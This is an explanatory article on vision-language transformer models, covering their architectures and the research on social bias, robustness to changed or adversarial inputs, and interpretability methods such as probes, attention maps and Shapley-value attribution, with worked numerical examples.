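# Bias, robustness and interpretability in vision-language transformer models

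## What a vision-language transformer is, and what the three questions ask

A vision-language transformer is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text as input and uses the transformer architecture to process both. These models answer questions about photographs, write captions, and find the picture that fits a search phrase. The first ones appeared in 2019, and since about 2020 researchers have asked three questions about them: whether they treat groups of people differently (bias), whether they still work well when the input changes (robustness), and whether anyone can explain what happens inside them (interpretability). The answers depend heavily on how a model is built, above all on where the network combines the image and the text.

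### From pixels to tokens

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each vector represents a token, a small unit of the input. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model stores a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Images have no ready-made units. Single pixels could serve as tokens in principle, but the computation required by the transformer's central operation grows with the square of the number of tokens, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels.

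*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used square patches instead. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. With 16-pixel patches, the 224-pixel image becomes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of the length the network uses, called a visual token. The network then adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, because the transformer would otherwise have no record of where in the image a patch came from. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. The paper found that by the end, neighbouring patches had similar embeddings, and the embeddings reflected the grid's rows and columns. An extra token that doesn't correspond to any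 patch goes at the front of the sequence, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

Vision-language models began using patches only in 2021, with *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021). Most earlier models first ran an object detector and made one token per detected region. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) kept between 10 and 36 boxes per image, each with a feature vector and five numbers for its location and size. A model built this way can recognise only the kinds of object its detector could recognise (Fields and Kennington, 2023, *Vision Language Transformers*). The usual detector covered 1,600 classes, according to *ViLT*, and running it took more computation than everything that followed. Detector regions do make a model easier to explain, because each token corresponds to a thing with a name, whereas a patch may hold half an ear and some grass.

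### Attention, heads and layers

Tokens exchange information through attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. From each token's vector the network computes three new ones, using learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

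$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that every token ends up with a set of positive weights that add to one. Its output is the average of the values under those weights. The square root is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token and leave almost no gradient to train on.

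For example, to update the vector for the caption word "dog" using the 196 patches of a photograph, the network compares the word's query with each patch's key and obtains 196 weights. If most of the weight falls on the patches that show the animal, the new vector consists mostly of information from those patches.

Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same sequence, while cross-attention takes queries from one sequence and keys and values from another. In both cases, the network runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, joined their outputs and projected the result back to the model's width. A layer consists of this multi-head attention followed by a small feed-forward network that transforms each token separately. Each of these two steps has a residual connection, which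 adds the step's output to the token's existing vector. The smallest standard vision transformer stacks 12 such layers, with 12 heads in each and vectors 768 numbers long.

In this literature, "embedding" can mean either the input vector for a single word piece or patch, or the single output vector that summarises an entire image or sentence.

### Fusion encoders

The first vision-language transformers were based on BERT, a text-only transformer that Google researchers trained in 2018 to fill in hidden words. These models, called fusion encoders, use attention to mix image and text tokens inside the network, and they come in two layouts.

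In a single-stream model, word tokens and visual tokens form one long sequence, and one stack of layers runs self-attention over all of it, so any word can draw on any part of the image from the first layer on. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) and ViLT use this layout. A dual-stream model such as ViLBERT or LXMERT has a separate stack for each input. At certain layers the stacks exchange keys and values, so that the text stream attends to the image and the image stream to the text. Lu and colleagues argued for two streams because region features are already the output of a deep network and need less further processing than words. In their experiments, the dual-stream model beat a single-stream version. Kim and colleagues preferred a single stream because a second one adds parameters. They also cite a 2020 comparison by Bugliarello and colleagues in which the performance gap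 between region-based models closed once the set-ups were controlled, so the layout may matter less than the early results suggested.

Both kinds trained on two main tasks. The first is masked prediction. The training program hides about 15% of the word tokens, and the model predicts each hidden token $t_m$ from the remaining text $t_{\setminus m}$ and the visual tokens $v$, minimising

$$-\log P(t_m \mid t_{\setminus m}, v).$$

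ViLBERT applied the same idea to the picture. It also hid about 15% of the regions, mostly by setting their features to zero, and trained the model to predict the object classes the detector had assigned to each one. Captions usually identify only what sort of thing is present, so the text would not have been enough to predict the exact features.

In the other task, image-text matching, ViLT had to classify an image and a text as matching or not. Half of the time, the training program replaced the image with a random one.

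BERT's tokenizer splits "giraffe" into "gi", "raf" and "fe". If training masks only the middle piece, the model can restore it from the other two without using the image. Kim and colleagues therefore masked whole words when training ViLT. But the rest of a caption often reveals the missing word too, and this difficulty has persisted in the field ever since.

Developers then fine-tuned the pre-trained network for a particular task by adding a small output layer and training a little further. For question answering, ViLBERT's output layer had a fixed list of 3,129 possible answers.

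### Dual encoders

A dual encoder uses one network to turn the image into a single vector and another to turn the text into a single vector. It compares the two only at the end, by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. A dual-stream fusion encoder, despite its similar name, mixes image and text inside the network.

The best-known dual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, a source that matters for social bias. They had first trained a transformer to predict the words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted the words without regard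 to their order. Switching the baseline from predicting words to matching captions to images made learning a further four times as efficient.

That task has a contrastive loss. Take a batch of N pairs, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of image i and $y_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length one so that their dot product is the cosine similarity. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss as

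$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i, out of all the images in the batch. The learned number t, which corresponds to an inverse temperature, controls how sharply the model separates near matches from good ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step pulled 32,768 correct pairs together and pushed more than a billion incorrect pairs apart.

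A model trained this way can classify images without further training. The user writes the category names, the text encoder embeds them, and the model assigns the image to the category whose embedding is closest to the image's. This method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train that network.

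The drawback is that no word interacts with a particular part of the image. Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters on NLVR2, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a statement about images is true. They trained a small classifier on CLIP's combined image and text vectors and got 50.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They tried only one way of combining the vectors, with three random seeds, but the result agrees with earlier failures of simple combination methods on the same benchmark.

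Later dual encoders changed the loss more than the layout. SigLIP, from Zhai and colleagues, classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or not. The probability of a match is $\sigma(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)$, where σ is the sigmoid function and b is a learned offset. The loss therefore needs no sum over the whole batch, which saves memory. In the SigLIP experiments, performance levelled off at batches of about 32,000 pairs. Work on new methods still starts from the CLIP and SigLIP objectives. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes both models and notes that they leave a "modality gap", a separation between image and text embeddings in the space they are supposed to share.

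### Large vision-language models

The third generation, large vision-language models (LVLMs), generates its answers as text. An LVLM has three parts: an image encoder that produces visual tokens, a connector that adapts them, and a language model that has usually been trained on a large amount of text before it receives any images. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, is an early example. According to Fields and Kennington, its connector reduces the encoder's output to a fixed number of visual tokens, and new cross-attention layers between the blocks of a pretrained language model let the text attend to them. In another common design, the connector is a small projection that gives visual tokens the same width as word tokens, and the language model processes both in one sequence.

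Training uses next-word prediction. For an image x and a caption or answer with words $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before position t. The image appears only as something the prediction may depend on. A language model that already knows which words tend to follow which can bring this loss down a long way with no help from the picture, so training that succeeds by this measure does not guarantee that the finished model relies on what the image shows.

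The form of the output also determines what researchers can measure. ViLBERT selects one answer from a list, and CLIP returns similarity scores that researchers can compare across groups of people. An LVLM returns free text, so researchers first have to decide how to score it.

### Bias, robustness and interpretability defined

Social bias is a systematic difference in what a model represents or outputs that depends on a person's perceived group, such as their gender or race. The group is "perceived" because a model receives only pixels and words, and researchers label the people in test images mostly by appearance. For example, Srinivasan and Bisk found that VL-BERT, an early fusion encoder, associated the word "purse" with women and "briefcase" with men (cited in Vatsa, Jain and Singh, 2024, *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*).

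Papers also use "bias" for something else. When a model answers that a banana is yellow although the banana in the photograph is green, many authors call this language bias. The answer comes from a language prior: what the model would favour from the text and its stored knowledge, whatever the image shows. Vatsa and colleagues treat the two under one heading, where "bias against a particular modality" stands next to gender and racial bias. The tests differ, however. To measure social bias, a researcher changes the person's apparent group and keeps the rest of the input as constant as possible. To measure a language prior, one changes or removes the image and keeps the question. The two can coincide, as when a model reports a purse in a picture of a woman with a briefcase, since the prior that overrides the image is then itself a gender stereotype. A model can also have either fault without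 the other. ("Inductive bias", a third use, refers to assumptions built into an architecture, such as a convolutional network's assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and has nothing to do with fairness.)

Robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay correct when its inputs change. Vatsa and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a matter of security in adversarial settings, where someone computes a small change to the input to cause an error. But their review also covers blurred images, reworded questions and inputs with the image or the text missing. The broader definition also includes distribution shift, in which the test data differ from the training data with no attacker involved, and spurious cues, such as a background that happened to appear with the right label in training.

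Interpretability concerns whether people can explain how a model reaches its output. The hard part is telling a faithful explanation, which describes what caused the output, from one that only looks plausible. A heat map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks plausible, but it is faithful only if the highlighted patches caused the model's answer. In 2023 the two broad groups of available methods were maps computed from attention weights or gradients, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information those activations contain.

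### The position in 2023

The three questions already had separate literatures when Vatsa, Jain and Singh circulated their survey in December 2023. It was an early attempt to cover all three for vision-language transformers, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024. Most of its evidence comes from fusion encoders, CLIP, older captioning networks and vision-only transformers, and very little concerns LVLMs. Four of the gaps that Vatsa and colleagues named relate directly to the three questions.

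There was no common metric for bias. Each of the seven studies tabulated in the survey used its own measure, and two of them applied different metrics to the same seven captioning models. A reader in 2023 could therefore rarely compare results to learn whether one model was more biased than another, or whether the field was improving.

Most robustness comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks used attacks that researchers had designed for convolutional networks. Several studies had concluded that transformers were more robust. Others replied that the comparisons were unfair and that, under matched conditions, transformers kept their advantage only on unfamiliar data, not against adversarial attacks. Vatsa and colleagues also objected to the method, and their point is fair, because a transformer that survives an attack aimed at another architecture may have weaknesses that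 nobody has tested. A few attacks built around patches and attention already existed, mostly for models that process only images.

Explanations relied heavily on attention weights, even though studies of text-only models had questioned whether those weights explain a model's decisions. Few studies had checked this for vision-language models, and the survey called for tests of faithfulness.

The last gap was in understanding what the image contributes. Many studies had found that the text influenced these models' decisions more than the image did, but Vatsa and colleagues knew of no systematic account of the image's role. They thought better pre-training tasks might increase its influence, and left open how much existing models used the image at all.

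## Whether the first models used the image: attention maps, probes and language shortcuts, 2018–2022

Visual question answering (VQA) was the main test for fusion encoders. The model receives a photograph and a question about it and must return a short answer, but it can get many of the answers right without using the image. In VQA v1, the first large dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin with "what sport is", according to the survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

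A second version, VQA v2, added a similar-looking image with a different answer for almost every question. Guessing from the question alone became harder but still worked fairly well. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) trained a network on VQA v2 with only the questions as input, and it scored 43%. Models of the time that also received the image scored between 52% and 60%. Ordinary accuracy can't show how much of the higher score comes from the image, because the training and test questions have the same mix of answers, so guessing habits learned in training also raise the test score.

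### Changing the answers between training and test

Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP ("changing priors"), so that the habit would no longer help models answer correctly. They pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group only if they have the same answer, such as "white". The researchers then assigned each whole group to either training or testing, and made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training. In the v1 edition, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

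Every model tested lost a large part of its score. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained and tested on each dataset.

| Model | VQA v2, all questions | VQA-CP v2, all questions | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Network that receives only the question | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
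| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The yes/no columns are the most informative. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, but the best model got 41%. A model that was only bad at processing images would score close to 50%. A model scores well below that only if it has learned an answer pattern that is wrong for the test and applies it.

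The overall drop is harder to interpret because the training and test sets share no answers to "what color" questions. Even a model that uses the image has to give an answer it has never seen in training for that kind of question, so the score reflects both reliance on language priors and difficulty in recombining what the model has learned.

Fusion encoders did better on VQA-CP than the earlier, pre-transformer models but still relied on language priors. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) reports that UNITER, a single-stream fusion encoder, scored 72.7% on VQA v2 but only 46.9% on VQA-CP v2. Language priors remain a problem in large models that generate their answers.

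### How VQA-CP went wrong

Researchers soon developed methods to improve scores on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined these methods and concluded that many of the gains did not reflect better use of the image. Among questions that open with the same phrase, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, so a method can score higher simply by avoiding answers that were common in training. Because VQA-CP has no official validation set, almost everyone had tuned their methods on the test set, which favors methods that exploit this inversion, even unintentionally.

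They made the point with a method that ignores the image and uses only the question's type, identified from its wording. It counts how often each answer follows each opening phrase in the training data, inverts the counts so that rare answers become likely, and samples an answer from the resulting distribution. On the VQA-CP yes/no questions it scored 83%, higher than every published method they listed. A second method took an ordinary trained model and discarded its highest-scoring answer to each question. This raised yes/no accuracy from 43% to 82% on the test set, but lowered it from 79% to 44% on held-out questions with the training distribution.

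Most researchers would have missed that second number because they usually checked ordinary performance by retraining the method on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and the inversion has little effect. Teney and colleagues recommended testing a single trained model on both kinds of data, and focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, because random guessing hardly ever gets those right. Their critique doesn't undermine the original finding that models rely on language priors, but it means that a high VQA-CP score is poor evidence that a method has fixed the problem.

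Another group of methods trained models to attend to the image regions that people had marked as relevant to the question, and these also did well on VQA-CP. In *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found that training a model to attend to random regions worked at least as well, so the gains didn't come from teaching models where to look.

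### Rare answers under natural conditions

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a benchmark that leaves the training data unchanged. It divides the test questions in an existing dataset, GQA, by how unusual the correct answer is in context. For example, red is a common colour for a rose but an unusual one for a violet.

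GQA suits this because its questions came from a program that worked from structured descriptions of the images, so each question belongs to a known group, such as questions about the colour of violets. For a group with $d$ possible answers, where answer $i$ has frequency $p_i$, the benchmark measures how evenly the answers are spread with the normalised entropy

$$\bar e = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i .$$

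The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and falls towards 0 as one answer becomes more dominant. Kervadec and colleagues kept only the groups with values below 0.9. Within each group, an answer belongs to the "tail" if its count is at most 1.2 times the group's average count per answer, and to the "head" otherwise. In a group with 100 questions and five different answers, the average is 20 questions per answer, so every answer with 24 or fewer goes into the tail.

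LXMERT, the best model in the comparison, correctly answered 57.7% of head questions, which have common answers, and 49.8% of tail questions, which have rare ones. A network that saw only the question scored 34.8% and 24.0%. LXMERT was plainly using the image, since it scored twice as high as the question-only network on rare answers, but it also relied on how common answers were. It did worse as the definition of rare became stricter. Under the strictest definition, it gave a common answer in place of the correct rare one on 42% of the questions.

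The eight-point gap is much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, but neither can be called the true size of the problem.

 

VQA-CP makes the answer patterns a model learns in training wrong for every question type, while GQA-OOD keeps them as useful as they would be for ordinary photographs. GQA-OOD is closer to how people use such models, but its automatically generated questions have a limited vocabulary.

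Kervadec and colleagues also gave a transformer the correct list of objects in each image in place of the detector's output, and its accuracy then hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models fall back on frequent answers largely when they can't recognise objects well enough to do better. They also retested three methods for reducing language priors on VQA-CP. One of these, LM, raised a standard model's accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%. But all three methods, though meant to reduce reliance on common answers, made the same model less accurate on the rare answers in the GQA-OOD tail, where LM lowered its accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%.

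### Rewording, editing and removing the input

Li, Gan and Liu assembled nine benchmarks covering four kinds of variation: reworded questions, questions that need logical reasoning, edited images, and changed answer frequencies (VQA-CP and GQA-OOD).

Without special training, UNITER beat many methods that were each designed for a single benchmark. On reworded questions, the smaller UNITER scored 64.6%, against 56.6% for the specialised method. It was still inconsistent, answering about 71% of these questions acceptably when they were scored one at a time but getting all four right in only 56% of the sets of four rewordings. On one set of yes/no questions, generated by rules to be close in meaning but have different answers, it scored exactly 50%.

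To improve on this, Li, Gan and Liu proposed MANGO, short for Multimodal Adversarial Noise Generator. A small network $g_\phi$ turns random numbers $\alpha$ into noise, which the training program adds to the image embeddings $v$. The noise network learns to make the main model $f_\theta$ fail, and the main model learns to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(v,w),y)+\beta\big(\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(v+g_\phi(\alpha),w),y)+\mathcal{L}_{kl}\big)\Big]$$

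Here $w$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the ordinary answer loss. The term $\mathcal{L}_{kl}$ measures how far the noise moves the model's distribution over answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the noisy part. The noise has a fixed length so it can't overwhelm the input. A second generator does the same for the words. MANGO also blanks out random image regions and inserts mask tokens into the questions.

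MANGO set new records on seven of the nine benchmarks, but most of the margin came from UNITER. On reworded questions, the larger UNITER model beat the earlier record by 11.7 points with MANGO and by 11.1 points without it. On VQA-LOL Compose, which joins questions with logical connectives, most of MANGO's gain came from masking. Adding noise to the images alone raised the score from 54.5% to 54.6%, and adding masking as well raised it to 56.7%. The test questions there are two to three times as long as the training questions, and inserted mask tokens lengthen the training questions, so some of the gain may come from the model getting used to longer inputs. On VQA-CP, MANGO improved the smaller model by only 0.6 points.

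By 2021, accuracy on VQA v2 was approaching that of humans, and two teams asked people to find questions that models still got wrong. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues showed volunteers an image and a leading model's answers, and asked them to find a question that the model got wrong. Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Adversarial VQA* (2021), collected questions in a similar way over several rounds, and reported that non-experts fooled the best models easily. The attacked model's low score means little, because the volunteers kept the questions it failed. Sheng and colleagues' finding that a wide range of other models did poorly on the same questions is more informative.

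Inputs can also be missing. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained ViLT on complete image-text pairs and then tested it with only 30% of the text available. On MM-IMDb, where the task is to assign genres to films, its score fell from 55.3 to 31.2, below the 35.0 of a ViLT trained on images alone. The model trained on pairs also did worse than the image-only model on a food recognition dataset (65.9 against 71.5), but it did better on Hateful Memes (60.2 against 56.3), where neither the picture nor the caption is usually enough by itself.

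When Ma, Ren and colleagues removed one input, the MM-IMDb model scored 47.4 from text alone and 35.0 from images alone. Oddly, the score was lower than 35.0 when some text remained, and the paper doesn't explain why. On Hateful Memes, the text-only and image-only scores were nearly equal, at 55.7 and 54.9. Which input a model depends on therefore varies with its training data. They also compared mixing the two inputs in the first layer with mixing them in the last. The better choice differed between datasets, but on MM-IMDb the difference was only 0.2 points, too small to support a firm conclusion.

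### Looking inside: probes

All of these tests judge a model by its answers, whereas probes work on its internal activations. A researcher might freeze the model and train a probe to predict the number of objects in the image from those activations. Even if the probe succeeds on new inputs, that result alone can't establish whether the model uses the information to answer.

In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) applied a set of tests called VALUE to UNITER and LXMERT. Some of the tests examined the attention weights directly. The summary token attended more to words than to image regions, and certain attention heads specialised in links between the two. Vatsa and colleagues treat this preference for text as confirmed by the rest of the literature, but the other studies of the period only partly support that view.

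Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, used the word "probing" more loosely. They asked models whether a sentence matched an image, rather than training a classifier on the activations. Their sentences covered 421 verbs, and the wrong image differed from the right one in the subject, the verb or the object. The models failed more often when the verb differed. It seems that a model can recognise a child and a street and still miss whether the child is crossing it. This is a failure to get information from the image, and it would look like reliance on text in any test where the usual verb happens to be right.

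Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, built probing datasets in which the answers are harder to guess from the text. The models did well on colour, where they combined the text and the image. For position and size, they seemed to rely on regularities in the text. Fine-tuning on a task that needs both inputs didn't reliably help.

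### Taking one input away, and sharing out the credit

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tested how much models used the image and the caption by removing each in turn. They hid a word in a caption and compared how well a model predicted it with and without the image. They also hid an image region and compared predictions of its object class with and without the caption. Removing the image made word prediction much worse, while removing the caption had much less effect on object prediction.

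This result and VALUE's measure different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Attention weights show where the summary token collects information, while removing an input shows whether a prediction depends on it. The tasks also differ. A caption describes its image, so the image is a strong clue to a missing word, whereas a VQA question often has a likely answer whatever the image shows.

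MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in a paper of that name in 2022, gives each input a share of the credit. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the tokens, and the payoff is the model's score for its output. With $n$ tokens in a set $N$, the value of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big]$$

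where $f(S)$ is the score when the model sees only the tokens in $S$ and the rest are masked. In words, it is the average change from adding the token, over every order in which the tokens could arrive. The text share is the sum of $|\phi_j|$ over the text tokens divided by the sum over all tokens.

For an input with one word and one image patch, the model's score might be 0.5 with both masked, 0.6 with only the word visible, 0.5 with only the patch visible and 0.9 with both visible. Adding the word raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.25. Adding the patch raises the score by 0 or 0.3, so its value is 0.15. The text share is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. The patch has no effect without the word, but it still gets part of the credit for their joint effect. A real input has too many subsets to try them all, so the method tries a sample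 of them.

Unlike a drop in accuracy, this measure works whether or not the answer is correct, so it can detect a model that uses the image but misreads it. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, and found that some models relied too heavily on text and others on the image. Together with the results on missing inputs, this is evidence against text dominance being a general property of these networks. The evidence for text dominance is strongest in VQA, where models can often guess the answer from the question, and for properties that the models perceive poorly, such as position and size.

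### Whether attention explains anything

VALUE's result on text and image is based on attention weights, and by 2020 NLP researchers had been debating for a year what those weights mean.

Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that the words with high attention were often not the words that mattered most according to gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For many inputs, they could also find a completely different set of attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so neither set can be treated as the reason for the prediction.

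Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased attention weights in text classifiers, starting from the largest, and counted how many they had to erase before the decision changed. Orderings that used gradients changed the decision after fewer erasures. High attention was too noisy a sign of importance to justify a particular decision.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one input at a time, after training, as though the weights could take any value. The model computes them with the same parameters for every input, so a fair challenge would be to train a whole model that makes the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried this, then fixed the resulting weights inside a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original model's weights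 helped that network more than the rival weights did, so they carried information about the task. On some datasets, uniform weights did just as well as learned attention, so there was nothing for attention to explain.

They also argued that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation. Someone who wants a plausible account can accept that several exist. That is reasonable, but it is a large concession. Showing that attention weights contain information about a task does not show that a given weight caused a given answer, which is what readers of heat maps usually assume.

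Nearly all of this evidence came from small text-only networks, many of them recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The problem may be worse in vision-language models, because in the upper layers of a fusion encoder the vector at a word's position already contains information from the image. When the summary token attends to that word, it may be receiving information that entered the word's vector from an image patch several layers earlier. Counting that weight as attention to text, as VALUE did, can overstate the role of text.

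### Tracing relevance through the layers

One early remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the input. It treats all heads alike and gives the same map whichever answer is being explained. *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) added gradients so that the map depends on the answer.

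Their method starts from the answer to be explained and its score $y$. For each layer it takes the attention matrix $A$ of every head and the gradient $\nabla A=\partial y/\partial A$, which gives the effect on the score of slightly increasing each weight. It multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the heads:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big]$$

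A weight now counts only if it is large and pushes the score up. The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, since each token at first contains only itself. From the first layer to the last, the method updates it by

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R .$$

The term $R$ alone represents the residual connection, and $\bar A R$ adds what the token has just received from other tokens, including anything they had received earlier.

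Consider a model with two tokens, a word and a patch, two layers and one head. The model reads its answer from the word's final vector. Rows show which token is receiving information and columns which token it comes from, with the word first. In layer 1, let

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1.0\\-0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.4\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

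The product in the lower left corner is −0.1, so it becomes zero. After this layer,

$$R=I+\bar A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.3&0.4\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In layer 2, let

$$A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&1.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row of the gradient is zero because nothing reads the patch's vector after the last layer. The update gives

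$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1.3&0.4\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.36\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.3&0.76\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is the explanation. Without the initial 1, the word has a relevance of 0.3 and the patch 0.76. The raw attention in the last layer was 0.8 for the word and 0.2 for the patch. A map of those weights would have ranked the word above the patch, even though attention to the word was lowering the score in that layer.

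For dual-stream models such as LXMERT, the method keeps four matrices, for text to text, image to image, and each direction between them. The two mixed ones start at zero. When text attends to the image, the update is

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}$$

where the bars on $R$ mark a rescaling that keeps relevance gathered within one stream from drowning out the rest. A patch thus gets credit even when it reached the text by way of another patch.

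The method hides any token that counted against the answer, because it sets negative values to zero. It also follows only the attention weights and leaves out what the feed-forward networks do to each vector. Its gradients describe the effects of very small changes, while people usually want to make claims about large ones, such as what the model would have answered without the dog.

### Testing the explanations

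Faithfulness tests check whether an explanation identifies the tokens a model relies on. Researchers usually delete tokens from most to least relevant, as ranked by the explanation, and track the model's accuracy. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should drop sharply early on, while deleting the least relevant tokens first should do little harm until many are gone. Chefer and colleagues ran both versions on LXMERT answering VQA questions, for image tokens and text tokens separately, and their rankings did better than those from raw attention and rollout.

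Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, also checked the direction of the effect. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a token that supports an answer from one that suppresses it. Their test removes the token with the most weight and checks whether the model's confidence changes in the direction the explanation implies. Most of the methods they examined often failed the test, and raw attention was among the worst.

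Deleting part of an input can lower a model's accuracy by more than the lost information accounts for. In work on missing inputs, ViLT with most of its text removed did worse than a model trained without text. Similarly, a model that has never seen a photograph with half its patches blank may fail because the input is unfamiliar, whichever patches are missing. MM-SHAP also masks tokens, so it has the same problem. Later work on large models often avoided this problem by using activation patching, which leaves the input whole and replaces an internal activation with one from another run.

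## Social bias in embeddings and the web data behind it, 2021–2026

The obvious way to test a model that outputs embeddings for social bias is to measure how close those embeddings are to each other, for example by checking whether the word "nurse" lies nearer to photographs of women than to photographs of men.

### The association score

Let $c$ be the embedding of a word, $F$ a set of embedded photographs of women and $M$ a set of embedded photographs of men. The association score is

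$$d(c)=\frac{\mu_F(c)-\mu_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\mu_F(c)$ and $\mu_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the photographs in each set, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities with all of them. The gap between the two averages is hard to interpret alone because cosine similarities span a wide range in some models and a narrow one in others. Dividing the gap by $\sigma(c)$ expresses it relative to how much the word's similarity typically varies across photographs.

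Suppose "nurse" has similarities of 0.28 and 0.24 with two photographs of women, and 0.22 and 0.18 with two of men. The averages are 0.26 and 0.20, so the gap is 0.06. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all four values, 0.036, gives a score of about 1.66. A positive score means the word is more similar on average to the photographs of women, and a negative score means it is more similar to those of men.

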